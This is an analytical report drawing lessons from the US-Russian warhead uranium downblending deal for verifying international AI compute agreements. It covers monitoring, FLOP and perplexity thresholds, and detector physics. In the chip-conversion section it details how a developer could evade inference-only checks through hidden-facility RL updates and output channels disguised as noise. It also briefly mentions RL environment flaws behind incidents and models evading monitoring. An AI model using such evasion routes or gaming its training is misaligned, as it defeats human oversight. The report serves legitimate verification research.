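# Monitoring Lessons from the Downblending of Russian Warhead Uranium for International Compute Agreements

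## The uranium deal and what a compute agreement would have to verify

Under an agreement that ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia took 500 metric tons of uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, diluted it into fuel for power stations and sold the fuel to the United States. American monitors visited the Russian plants to check the dilution, and Russian monitors visited American plants to check what became of the fuel, but neither government showed the other how it built a warhead.

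Governments that wanted to limit each other's artificial intelligence would face a similar difficulty, because they would have to check computing done in buildings that hold military and commercial secrets. Writers on AI verification already draw on the nuclear record. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, for example, draws on Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. The uranium purchase gets much less attention, and there seems to be no detailed study of its lessons for AI computing. Any parallel between the purchase and a compute agreement is therefore an inference from separate records.

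### From warheads to reactor fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 and the process of raising that share, which modern plants do by running a uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. By convention, uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and below that it is low-enriched uranium (LEU).

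Lowering uranium's enrichment is far easier than raising it. In downblending, a plant operator mixes HEU with barely enriched uranium, called blendstock, to make LEU. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* (Pavlov and Rybachenkov, 2013) reports that by 2000 Russia was diluting 30 tons of HEU a year with 1.5 percent enriched blendstock to make 900 tons of LEU. If the HEU was 90 percent enriched, it held 27 tons of uranium-235, and the 870 tons of blendstock added about 13 more. The resulting LEU was therefore roughly 4.5 percent uranium-235, an ordinary level for reactor fuel.

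The idea came from Thomas Neff, a senior researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published it in *The New York Times* in October 1991. Three months earlier, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the START I treaty, which committed each to cut about 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and many Western experts doubted that anyone could keep its arsenal safe. Moscow badly needed hard currency, and its nuclear industry was losing its state funding. Neff proposed that Russia dilute the uranium in its own plants, which would keep Russian nuclear workers employed. Russia also insisted on this because the exact isotopic composition of its weapons uranium was classified, so it could not send undiluted HEU to the United States.

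Formal negotiations began in the summer of 1992, and President George H. W. Bush announced an initialled text on 31 August, in the *Statement on the Russia-United States Agreement on the Disposition of Uranium* (1992). The two governments signed the *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* on 18 February 1993. It set a pace of at least 10 tons of HEU a year for five years and at least 30 tons a year after that. It would last until Russia had converted the full 500 tons and the fuel had reached commercial customers, though either government could leave on twelve months' notice.

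The United States and Russia each named an executive agent to carry out the sale, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) and Techsnabexport (Tenex), both state-run at the time. The two companies signed their contract on 14 January 1994. The negotiators had hoped for a first delivery by October 1993, but it came in 1995, when a plant in the Urals turned about 6 tons of HEU into 186 tons of LEU. Disputes over payment later stopped deliveries for months at a time, but the programme finished in November 2013, when the final cargo left St. Petersburg for Baltimore, as The Moscow Times reported in *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). By Pavlov and Rybachenkov's count, Russia had by then made 15,200 tons of LEU from the 500 tons of HEU, and this LEU had supplied about half of American reactor fuel for almost twenty years.

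People usually describe the 500 tons of HEU as 20,000 warheads, an equivalent that works out to 25 kilograms each. The monitors measured uranium and did not count warheads.

### What each side wanted to know

The United States wanted proof that Russia was diluting uranium from weapons. Delivery of the fuel alone could not prove this. Russia had a large enrichment industry, and without checks it could in principle have enriched ordinary uranium to 4 or 5 percent, shipped that, and kept its bomb material. American monitors therefore needed to follow the uranium from the weapon parts onward.

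Russia wanted assurance that the fuel would stay in peaceful use after delivery. LEU cannot be used in a bomb as it is, but much of the enrichment work is already done, and a state with enrichment plants could enrich it further. So the United States promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes and accepted international safeguards on it.

The 1993 text fixed the principle and put off the detail. Before anyone signed a sales contract, the two governments had to settle "transparency measures", meaning rules on accounting for the material and on access to it from the moment Russia released the HEU until it became LEU. In the finished arrangement the visits ran both ways. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013), American monitors had access to four Russian sites:

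- the Siberian Chemical Enterprises in Seversk
- the Mayak Production Association in Ozersk
- the Ural Electrochemical Integrated Enterprise in Novouralsk
- the Electrochemical Plant in Zelenogorsk

Weapon parts arrived in sealed containers at Seversk and Ozersk, where workers cut the metal into shavings and burned it to an oxide. Seversk did its own blending, and the rest of the oxide went to Novouralsk or Zelenogorsk. In the United States, Russian monitors could visit the enrichment plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky, and four reactor fuel factories.

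(Pavlov and Rybachenkov list a plant at Angarsk in place of Mayak. They are counting enrichment plants that joined the programme, whereas the laboratory lists the sites that Americans monitored, which may be all there is to the difference.)

Both accounts come from participants. Livermore developed some of the measuring equipment and supplied monitors. Pavlov had been an official in the Russian atomic ministry, and Rybachenkov defended the deal before the Russian parliament. Their involvement is a reason to discount phrases such as "an unqualified success", though the accounts agree on the amount of HEU and the outline of what happened.

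The American aim was also limited in a way that matters for the comparison. Nobody asked Russia to prove that it had no other weapons uranium, and it plainly had more. At the parliamentary hearing in 1999, Rybachenkov cited Western estimates that 700 tons would remain after the sale. The monitors only had to confirm that the material in particular containers was weapons uranium and that it ended up as fuel.

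### Compute, and three things states might promise

AI systems run on specialised processors called AI chips, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which connect them and supply power and cooling. Compute is the processing the chips do. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

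A developer uses compute in two main ways. Training runs a model over huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) observes that most proposals for monitoring AI start from the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that advanced AI requires compute, big data centres are hard to hide, and chips can be counted and withheld, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. In these respects chips seem a little like uranium, but the outside of a chip does not show what it has been used for. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*,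 points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all use the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell which of these a building is for by counting its processors.

What inspectors would need to find out depends on what the states had promised, and the proposals contain three rather different promises.

A state could accept a cap on the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the fullest draft of such an agreement, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above set FLOP thresholds and track AI chips to enforce the ban. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can get more out of the same compute. To verify a cap, inspectors would need to know how much computation went into any single model and be confident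 that no large run had taken place elsewhere.

The promise could instead concern what certain chips are used for. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) gives the example of a state showing that its civilian computers do civilian work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) applies the idea to companies, which would each log their workloads and publish how their compute is divided among them. In the paper's illustration, a company that is not holding back uses 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable. Under the scheme, that share falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Counting FLOP doesn't help verify this kind of promise, because the total may not change. Inspectors would have to tell one kind of work from another.

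The last possibility is a limit on how capable models may become, regardless of how they were built. In Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, the United States and China pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. A capability limit comes closest to addressing what people worry about, but it is the hardest to verify. The Scientific Advisory Board thinks states could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future, but that present techniques are inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to an outside party. That is presumably why Plan A also has inspectors count chips and audit data centres, using compute rules as a proxy for the capability limit.

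The uranium deal included something like the second promise, since the United States undertook to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes. It had no equivalent of a ban on undeclared activity, which both the training cap and the capability limit need. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists verifying such a ban among the field's main difficulties, because it is harder for a state to show that something did not happen than that it did.

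### Why a promise is not enough

Two rivals may both prefer a mutual limit to a race and still fail to keep one. Each can gain ground by secretly carrying on while the other holds back, and each knows that the other can too. Verification would let either side notice cheating in time to respond. The Scientific Advisory Board adds that the prospect of getting caught deters cheating, and that verification also benefits a complying state by letting it show its compliance.

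Gan turns this into a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs twelve months to catch up. This is longer than the initial gap because 81 percent of the follower's early progress in the model comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. A joint pause protects both countries, as long as each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. But the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster. After two years, the follower's catch-up time drops from twelve months to under six.

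Shorter warning times require heavier monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan assumes what each country has to gain and lose. The mechanism seems sound wherever chips keep accumulating, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would not break down in this way.

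The risk from the uranium, by contrast, shrank over time. A ton of HEU was no more dangerous in 2013 than in 1993, and each year's blending reduced what remained of the 500 tons, so the two governments could start slowly, as they did.

Monitoring also exposes secrets, a drawback that Gan acknowledges leaving out of the model. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure one side can endanger the other. For AI, the secrets include model weights, training methods and military uses.

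Proposals differ sharply on how much the need to protect confidential data should delay an agreement. Harack puts his hope in computing techniques that would let inspectors run an agreed test on private data and see only the result, although he doubts that today's versions would withstand a determined great power. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies now, with read-only access to code, work logs and internal messages, and treats privacy-preserving tools as desirable extras. The uranium monitors' access fell between these two approaches, since they worked inside the plants but parts of the process were closed to them.

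### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement limits AI compute or model training. So far, the United States and China have only announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, after a state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

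When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Bessent did not describe any way to verify this. In the same week, Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

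In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Researchers have made more progress than diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other researchers, sets out several approaches to checking claims about AI and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

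The uranium deal also began as a researcher's proposal, and it was signed sixteen months later. It was possible partly because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays that a detector can count through the wall of a closed container, and because nobody can copy a ton of it. It also depended on design decisions, such as diluting the uranium in Russia, letting both sides send monitors, and tying the arrangement to a sale.

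## What counts as conversion, and whether it can be undone

Uranium suited a conversion deal because its enrichment, which can be measured, distinguishes bomb material from fuel. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report that the world market limits reactor fuel to 5 percent enrichment. This is so far below weapons-grade that an instrument with an error of several percentage points could still tell the two apart. Downblending also can't be reversed chemically, because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Anyone who wants 90 percent material again has to run the mixture through an enrichment plant.

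The LEU also had to meet American fuel standards, which covered more than enrichment. Weapons uranium contains uranium-234, a lighter isotope that absorbs neutrons and makes reactor fuel less effective. A joint working group therefore accepted a Russian proposal to make the blendstock by re-enriching depleted uranium, left over from earlier enrichment, to 1.5 percent. The resulting LEU met the standards. For arms control, the two governments only needed to check the enrichment level against a threshold, which stayed the same for twenty years because it was based on physics.

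### How much of the work survives dilution

Pavlov and Rybachenkov call the agreement an instrument of "irreversible nuclear disarmament". Any state with centrifuges can re-enrich LEU, so the conversion is irreversible only to a degree. That degree can be measured in separative work units (SWU), the standard unit for the effort needed to enrich uranium.

The calculation starts from a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the enrichment as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. An enrichment plant takes in F kilograms of feed and puts out P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, the depleted remainder. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the three enrichments fix the amounts:

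F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P

The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

Suppose the plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent HEU and leaves tails of 0.3 percent. If it starts from natural uranium, it needs 218.2 kilograms of feed, and the separative work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU. If it starts from LEU at 4.4 percent, it needs 21.9 kilograms of feed, and the separative work is 1.758 + 20.9 × 5.771 − 21.9 × 2.808, or about 61 SWU.

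| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg of 90 percent HEU | Separative work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.711 percent) | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| LEU (4.4 percent) | 22 kg | 61 SWU |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU |

So 132 of the 193 SWU, about two thirds, remain in the LEU. This is because most of the effort of enrichment goes into removing uranium-238, and nearly 200 of the original 218 kilograms are already gone when a plant starts from reactor fuel.

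The formula also matches the figures in the sale. At 4.4 percent, the 900 tons of LEU Russia made each year contain about 5.4 million SWU and correspond to about 9,000 tons of natural uranium. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report that Russia charged for 5.5 million SWU and 9,000 tons. To recover the 30 tons of HEU blended each year, Russia would have needed about 660 of those 900 tons and 1.8 million SWU, roughly a third of the SWU it sold annually. If the LEU had stayed in Russia, dilution would have moderately delayed a return to HEU.

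Shipping the diluted uranium abroad made the conversion much harder to reverse, since Russia no longer held the material. Burning it in American reactors then made the conversion irreversible in practice. Fission uses up most of the uranium-235 and leaves the rest in intensely radioactive spent fuel, at an enrichment not far from that of natural uranium. Nobody would make a bomb from that when fresh ore is easier to handle. (Reactors also produce some plutonium, but the United States had plenty already.) This suggests calling a conversion irreversible when undoing it would cost at least as much as starting again from ore. Spent fuel meets that standard, but diluted uranium does not, because re-enriching it costs only about a third as much as starting again.

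Even then, only the downblending of the 500 tons was irreversible. Russia kept its centrifuges and, by the Western estimates mentioned earlier, about 700 tons of HEU, so it could have made more warheads without recovering the uranium it had sold.

### The plutonium agreement

Plutonium has no convenient counterpart to uranium-238, so a state cannot blend weapons plutonium with another isotope to make ordinary fuel that is useless for bombs. It can irradiate the plutonium in a reactor or mix it with another substance, though a chemical plant could later separate the two.

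In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tons of surplus weapons plutonium, out of stocks of about 90 and 128 tons respectively. Under an amended agreement that took effect in 2011, both would make the plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and irradiate it. The aim was to meet the "spent fuel standard", which requires the plutonium to be about as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel.

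On the American side, construction of a MOX factory in South Carolina began in 2007, and costs rose until President Obama moved to cancel it in 2016. His administration proposed instead to mix the plutonium with nonradioactive material and bury it in a repository in New Mexico. The Energy Department later estimated the remaining cost of this plan at about $20 billion, against $49 billion for MOX. Russia, meanwhile, had built its own MOX plant and was making fuel for a fast reactor.

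President Putin objected that the United States would be able to extract the diluted plutonium and use it in weapons again, and in October 2016 he suspended the agreement. His objection had merit, because the isotopes in the buried plutonium would be unchanged and the amended agreement required both governments' written consent for any method other than irradiation. The United States could answer that digging up and purifying the material would be slow and hard to hide, and that a country with tens of tons of other plutonium had little reason to try. Russia had other grievances too. The suspension decree also cited unfriendly American actions, and the accompanying bill tied any resumption to the lifting of sanctions and a smaller NATO presence in eastern Europe.

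Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement in October 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Energy Department to halt most of its plutonium dilution programme and to offer the plutonium to reactor companies as fuel.

Both governments agreed on the amount, 34 tons of plutonium, but disagreed about which end state counted as disposal. The uranium deal had settled that question in practice by sending the product abroad to be used as reactor fuel. Drafters of a compute agreement would do well to settle it in the text, though it is hard to say what the end state could be for computing.

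### Why chips have no equivalent of spent fuel

Computing does not wear out chips enough to matter. A chip used to answer customers' questions today can be used to train a model next week after a software change. The closest equivalent in the uranium deal is the centrifuge, which the deal did not restrict. The deal even gave Russia's enrichment plants more work, because they made the blendstock.

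A model's weights, which the chips produce, are also a poor stand-in for HEU. A developer can delete the weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and no measurement of the inspected machine would reveal the copy. We can therefore infer from the two records that "conversion" of compute can only mean putting chips into a condition that makes training slow or difficult. An agreement would need a standard for what counts as converted, as there was for uranium, and some reason to think the condition will last.

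### Thresholds in FLOP, and why they drift

The usual threshold is an amount of training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need about twelve days to reach that threshold.

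*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists the advantages of using training compute as a threshold. Training compute correlates with capability and cost, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing proprietary information. It can be measured from the hardware, using the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, or from the model, using its size and the amount of data it processed. An inspector can compare the two results.

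The link between FLOP and capability keeps changing. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), then after three years a fixed cap would allow abilities that originally required eight times the cap. Developers also improve models after pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the usual next phase, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Some systems also do better by computing for longer before they answer. That computation happens during inference, so a count of training FLOP leaves it out. Erben and colleagues add that techniques such as training on another model's outputs make it unclear which computation to count.

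They still regard compute as the best measure available before deployment, and recommend using a regularly revised compute threshold to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models. That is reasonable for a regulator, which can change its own threshold, but two rival states would have to renegotiate theirs, and the side with the better algorithms would have a reason to delay.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on advanced AI assumed progress through larger pretraining runs just as that approach seemed to be stalling. Pretraining has since sped up, but recent disclosures support the paper's worry about thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news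 report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent gain to algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26, the figure in California's law, could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

The news matters for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter points out that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, relies on inspectors watching every cluster big enough to exploit new algorithms. The less compute a frontier model needs, the more clusters qualify, including small unregistered ones. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the strongest may well have used more. That is a fair point and makes the problem less severe, but an agreement meant to last a decade would still have to cope with further gains in efficiency.

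### Limiting capability directly

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different pass mark. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

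Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that a model's intelligence comes from training a good predictor and that most of modern AI's techniques merely harness it, so perplexity tracks what matters most. The post includes OpenAI's scores for 13 models on text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times faster. A perplexity cap would register efficiency gains that a FLOP cap misses. A comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone.

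Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built the idea into a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify a figure for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

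Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, chiefly because it does not account for RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

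Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push them towards RL, where training can more easily produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of RL environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

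Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* helps estimate how much a perplexity cap would slow AI progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that it carries over cleanly, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into improving their models in ways the cap doesn't restrict.

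Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still support the cap as a start. As an example of gaming, they describe a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch such a crude trick by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities.

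That might work between companies, but between states it would give a rival access to the developer's most sensitive files. The uranium monitors, by contrast, could determine enrichment without learning how the warhead worked. Even a valid perplexity test requires running a secret model on text that the developer has never trained on, so the inspecting state would need to keep the text secret too.

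### Ways to convert chips

Destroying chips is the closest analogue to burning uranium. It is permanent for each chip, but it has little lasting effect on the total stock while factories keep running. In the model by Gan described earlier, the number of chips doubles every six months, so factories make as many chips in half a year as already exist. At that rate, destroying every AI chip in the world would set the stock back by only six months unless production also stopped. By contrast, both countries had stopped producing HEU for weapons before they signed the uranium deal. Destroying chips also eliminates their civilian value, whereas the diluted HEU was sold as fuel.

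The other options keep chips in service but try to make them bad at training. They rely on training needing far more communication than inference. During training, chips in different racks (the cabinets of servers in a data centre) must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's weights, whereas inference passes little more than text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week's research, examines the implications.

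Inspectors could replace the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections of about 100 megabytes a second, a 4,000-fold cut. They could also limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second, since serving text to customers takes only about 20. Developers can let groups of chips train separately and merge the results about 2,000 times less often, with little loss in quality, and can compress what they send about 100-fold. If those savings multiply cleanly, they reduce traffic about 200,000-fold, which more than makes up for the slower connections but not for the 100-kilobyte limit, a 4-million-fold cut.

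RL gives developers a way around even the tighter limit. Much of RL is the model attempting tasks, which is ordinary inference. A developer could generate the attempts on declared inference servers and compute the updates in a hidden facility with perhaps 5 percent of its chips. Sending a 3-gigabyte portion of the new weights to the declared servers through the narrow connection would take about eight hours. Updates now happen every few minutes, but RL seems to tolerate the delay. The developer could get the results out by disguising them as normal variation in the servers' output. Recomputation checks declared work by repeating a sample of it, but in current prototypes about 1 percent of output can deviate without arousing suspicion. The author expects that verification of this quality would hardly slow training.

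Regular memory wipes would prevent much of this. The inspected servers fill their memory with random-looking data generated from an agreed seed, and the inspecting side requests pieces of it from randomly chosen chips. A chip can respond fast enough only if it holds the data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. The developer then reloads an approved model over a fast channel. If wipes happened every minute, a developer limited to 100 kilobytes a second could smuggle in only about 5 megabytes between them, and nobody seems to have split a leading model into pieces that small without ruining it.

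Current hardware cannot yet be wiped thoroughly or quickly enough. To be sure that no small model survives, a wipe has to cover more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory. Amodo's test on a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the disks out of the racks would remove most of that untouched storage and might bring the time under an hour, which is still too long.

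An inference-only site would combine these measures with a check that approved models account for nearly all of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that the check must cover more than 95 percent of the site's compute, because a smaller leak adds little to what a cheat could do in hidden facilities. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent algorithms that get round this check, wipes every few minutes, or recomputation accurate enough to cut the hidden channel from 1 percent of output to below 0.01 percent, so any one of the three would delay training by at least that long. The author does not apply this estimate to a period in which AI is rapidly inventing algorithms, and McCandlish expects AI to take on more of that research. An inference-only site would also leave a state free to have its existing models compute for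 longer on each problem.

All these conditions last only as long as someone enforces them. Nobody has to guard spent fuel against re-enrichment, but a state that expelled the inspectors could reconnect its cables and stop the wipes, probably within weeks. It would then have a large stock of chips and, unless research had also stopped, better training methods that it had not yet used. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and warn that a company breaking a perplexity cap could return close to its old trend very quickly. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well as the training runs, which means monitoring what researchers work on.

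## Confirming weapons-grade uranium without revealing weapon parts

At Seversk and Ozersk, American monitors had to confirm that sealed containers held weapons uranium, but Russia would not let them see the parts inside. Both governments treated the shapes of weapon components as secret, and a careless measurement could also have revealed the parts' size or the amount of uranium. So the monitors followed the metal from one stage to the next and measured only its share of uranium-235.

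### One batch, from container to oxide

*U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) describes how monitors checked shipments from the warhead dismantlement plants, which Americans could not visit. When a shipment arrived, the monitors recorded the containers' serial numbers and used a portable detector to check that the closed containers held HEU. They also measured a second container, used within the plant, to make sure it was empty. Technicians then moved the weapon part into this shop container, and the monitors measured both containers again, expecting HEU in the shop container and none in the transport container. This let them follow a part from one container to the other without seeing it.

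Workers next cut the part into shavings, a step the monitors still could not watch in 1999. The monitors saw the uranium only once it was in a tray as shavings, which no longer had a secret shape, and they measured the tray. From then on they could watch the uranium itself. Workers put the shavings in a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall) and set them alight. The monitors put an American seal on the glovebox and did other work while the metal burned to an oxide. They then watched workers remove the oxide and measured that too.

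The oxide then went through chemical purification. Russia had added this step in 1996 because some early shipments contained traces of plutonium and other impurities, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The monitors watched the oxide go in and come out, and watched workers pack it for shipping. They recorded each container's serial number, production lot and gross weight, and measured it once more.

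The list includes weights only at this point, and not for the containers that held weapon parts, probably because those weights would have suggested how much uranium a warhead used. The weight of a can of purified oxide does not suggest this if its lot combines several parts.

The monitors also sealed randomly selected containers before shipment between plants and checked the seals on arrival. At Zelenogorsk and Seversk they measured the oxide again, watched workers load it into reactors that turned it into uranium hexafluoride, and measured the cylinders of hexafluoride.

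By this list, a single batch needed seven readings before it left the first plant, two of them to show that a container was empty. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory puts the total at 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year, and Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, put it at more than 3,000. The Americans made up to 24 special visits a year, so a five-day visit may have involved more than 100 readings, and the instrument had to be quick.

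### How the detector measured enrichment

Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). In the portable instrument, these rays struck a sodium iodide crystal about an inch across, which flashed each time it absorbed one. The electronics sorted the flashes by brightness, which indicates energy, and a laptop counted those near 186 keV. A metal shield with a half-inch opening limited the measurement to a small patch of the container.

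The method works because uranium absorbs its own gamma rays. Suppose a flat piece of uranium has thickness T and enrichment x. Rays from deep inside must pass through the metal in front of them, so the rate at which they leave the front surface is proportional to

x × (1 − e^(−aT))

where a describes how strongly uranium absorbs the rays. The bracket quickly approaches 1 as the piece gets thicker. Decman, Bandong and colleagues (2008), in *Portable NDA Equipment for Enrichment Measurements in the HEU Transparency Program*, call a sample infinitely thick once it weakens the rays a hundredfold, which takes about 3 millimetres of uranium metal or 1.4 centimetres of solid uranium hexafluoride. Any uranium behind that layer can add at most about 1 percent to the count. A 3-millimetre sheet and a solid block of the same metal therefore give nearly the same reading, provided that each fills the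 detector's view.

The laptop converted the count rate R into enrichment:

Enrichment = K × C × e^(μt) × R

K is a constant that the Americans found by measuring uranium of known enrichment. C corrects for the chemical form and is 1.00 for oxide and 0.98 for metal. The exponential corrects for gamma rays absorbed by a container wall of thickness t, where μ describes how strongly the wall absorbs them. A 6-millimetre steel wall stops about half of the rays, so the correction roughly doubles the count.

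The reading covers only the outermost layer, so it is accurate only for uniform material. An object with a thin layer of HEU over another material would pass. Later steps made this deception much harder, because cutting exposed the inside of the part and the monitors then measured the shavings and the oxide.

The laboratories already had a more accurate instrument with a germanium detector, which separates gamma rays that differ in energy by 1 or 2 keV, whereas sodium iodide blurs together rays within 15 to 20 keV of each other. *Portable NDA Equipment for Enrichment Measurements for the HEU Transparency Program* (Decman, Glaser and colleagues, 1999) says that the programme chose sodium iodide because a germanium system "might reveal sensitive information". The 2008 paper mentions only that sodium iodide was compact, cheap and easy to maintain, and both reasons may be true.

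Sodium iodide detectors could overstate enrichment when measuring through steel. In a laboratory test on uranium enriched to 93 percent, the reading was correct with nothing in the way but rose to 106 percent, an impossible figure, behind 3.6 millimetres of steel. The germanium detector gave 92.5 percent in the same test. A sodium iodide detector has to count gamma rays over a wide band of energies. That band includes rays scattered by the steel, which the wall correction assumes are lost. Decman and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating the instruments on samples that resembled the material the plants handled. They put the accuracy in the field at plus or minus 5 percent, which was enough to confirm that the uranium was weapons-grade.

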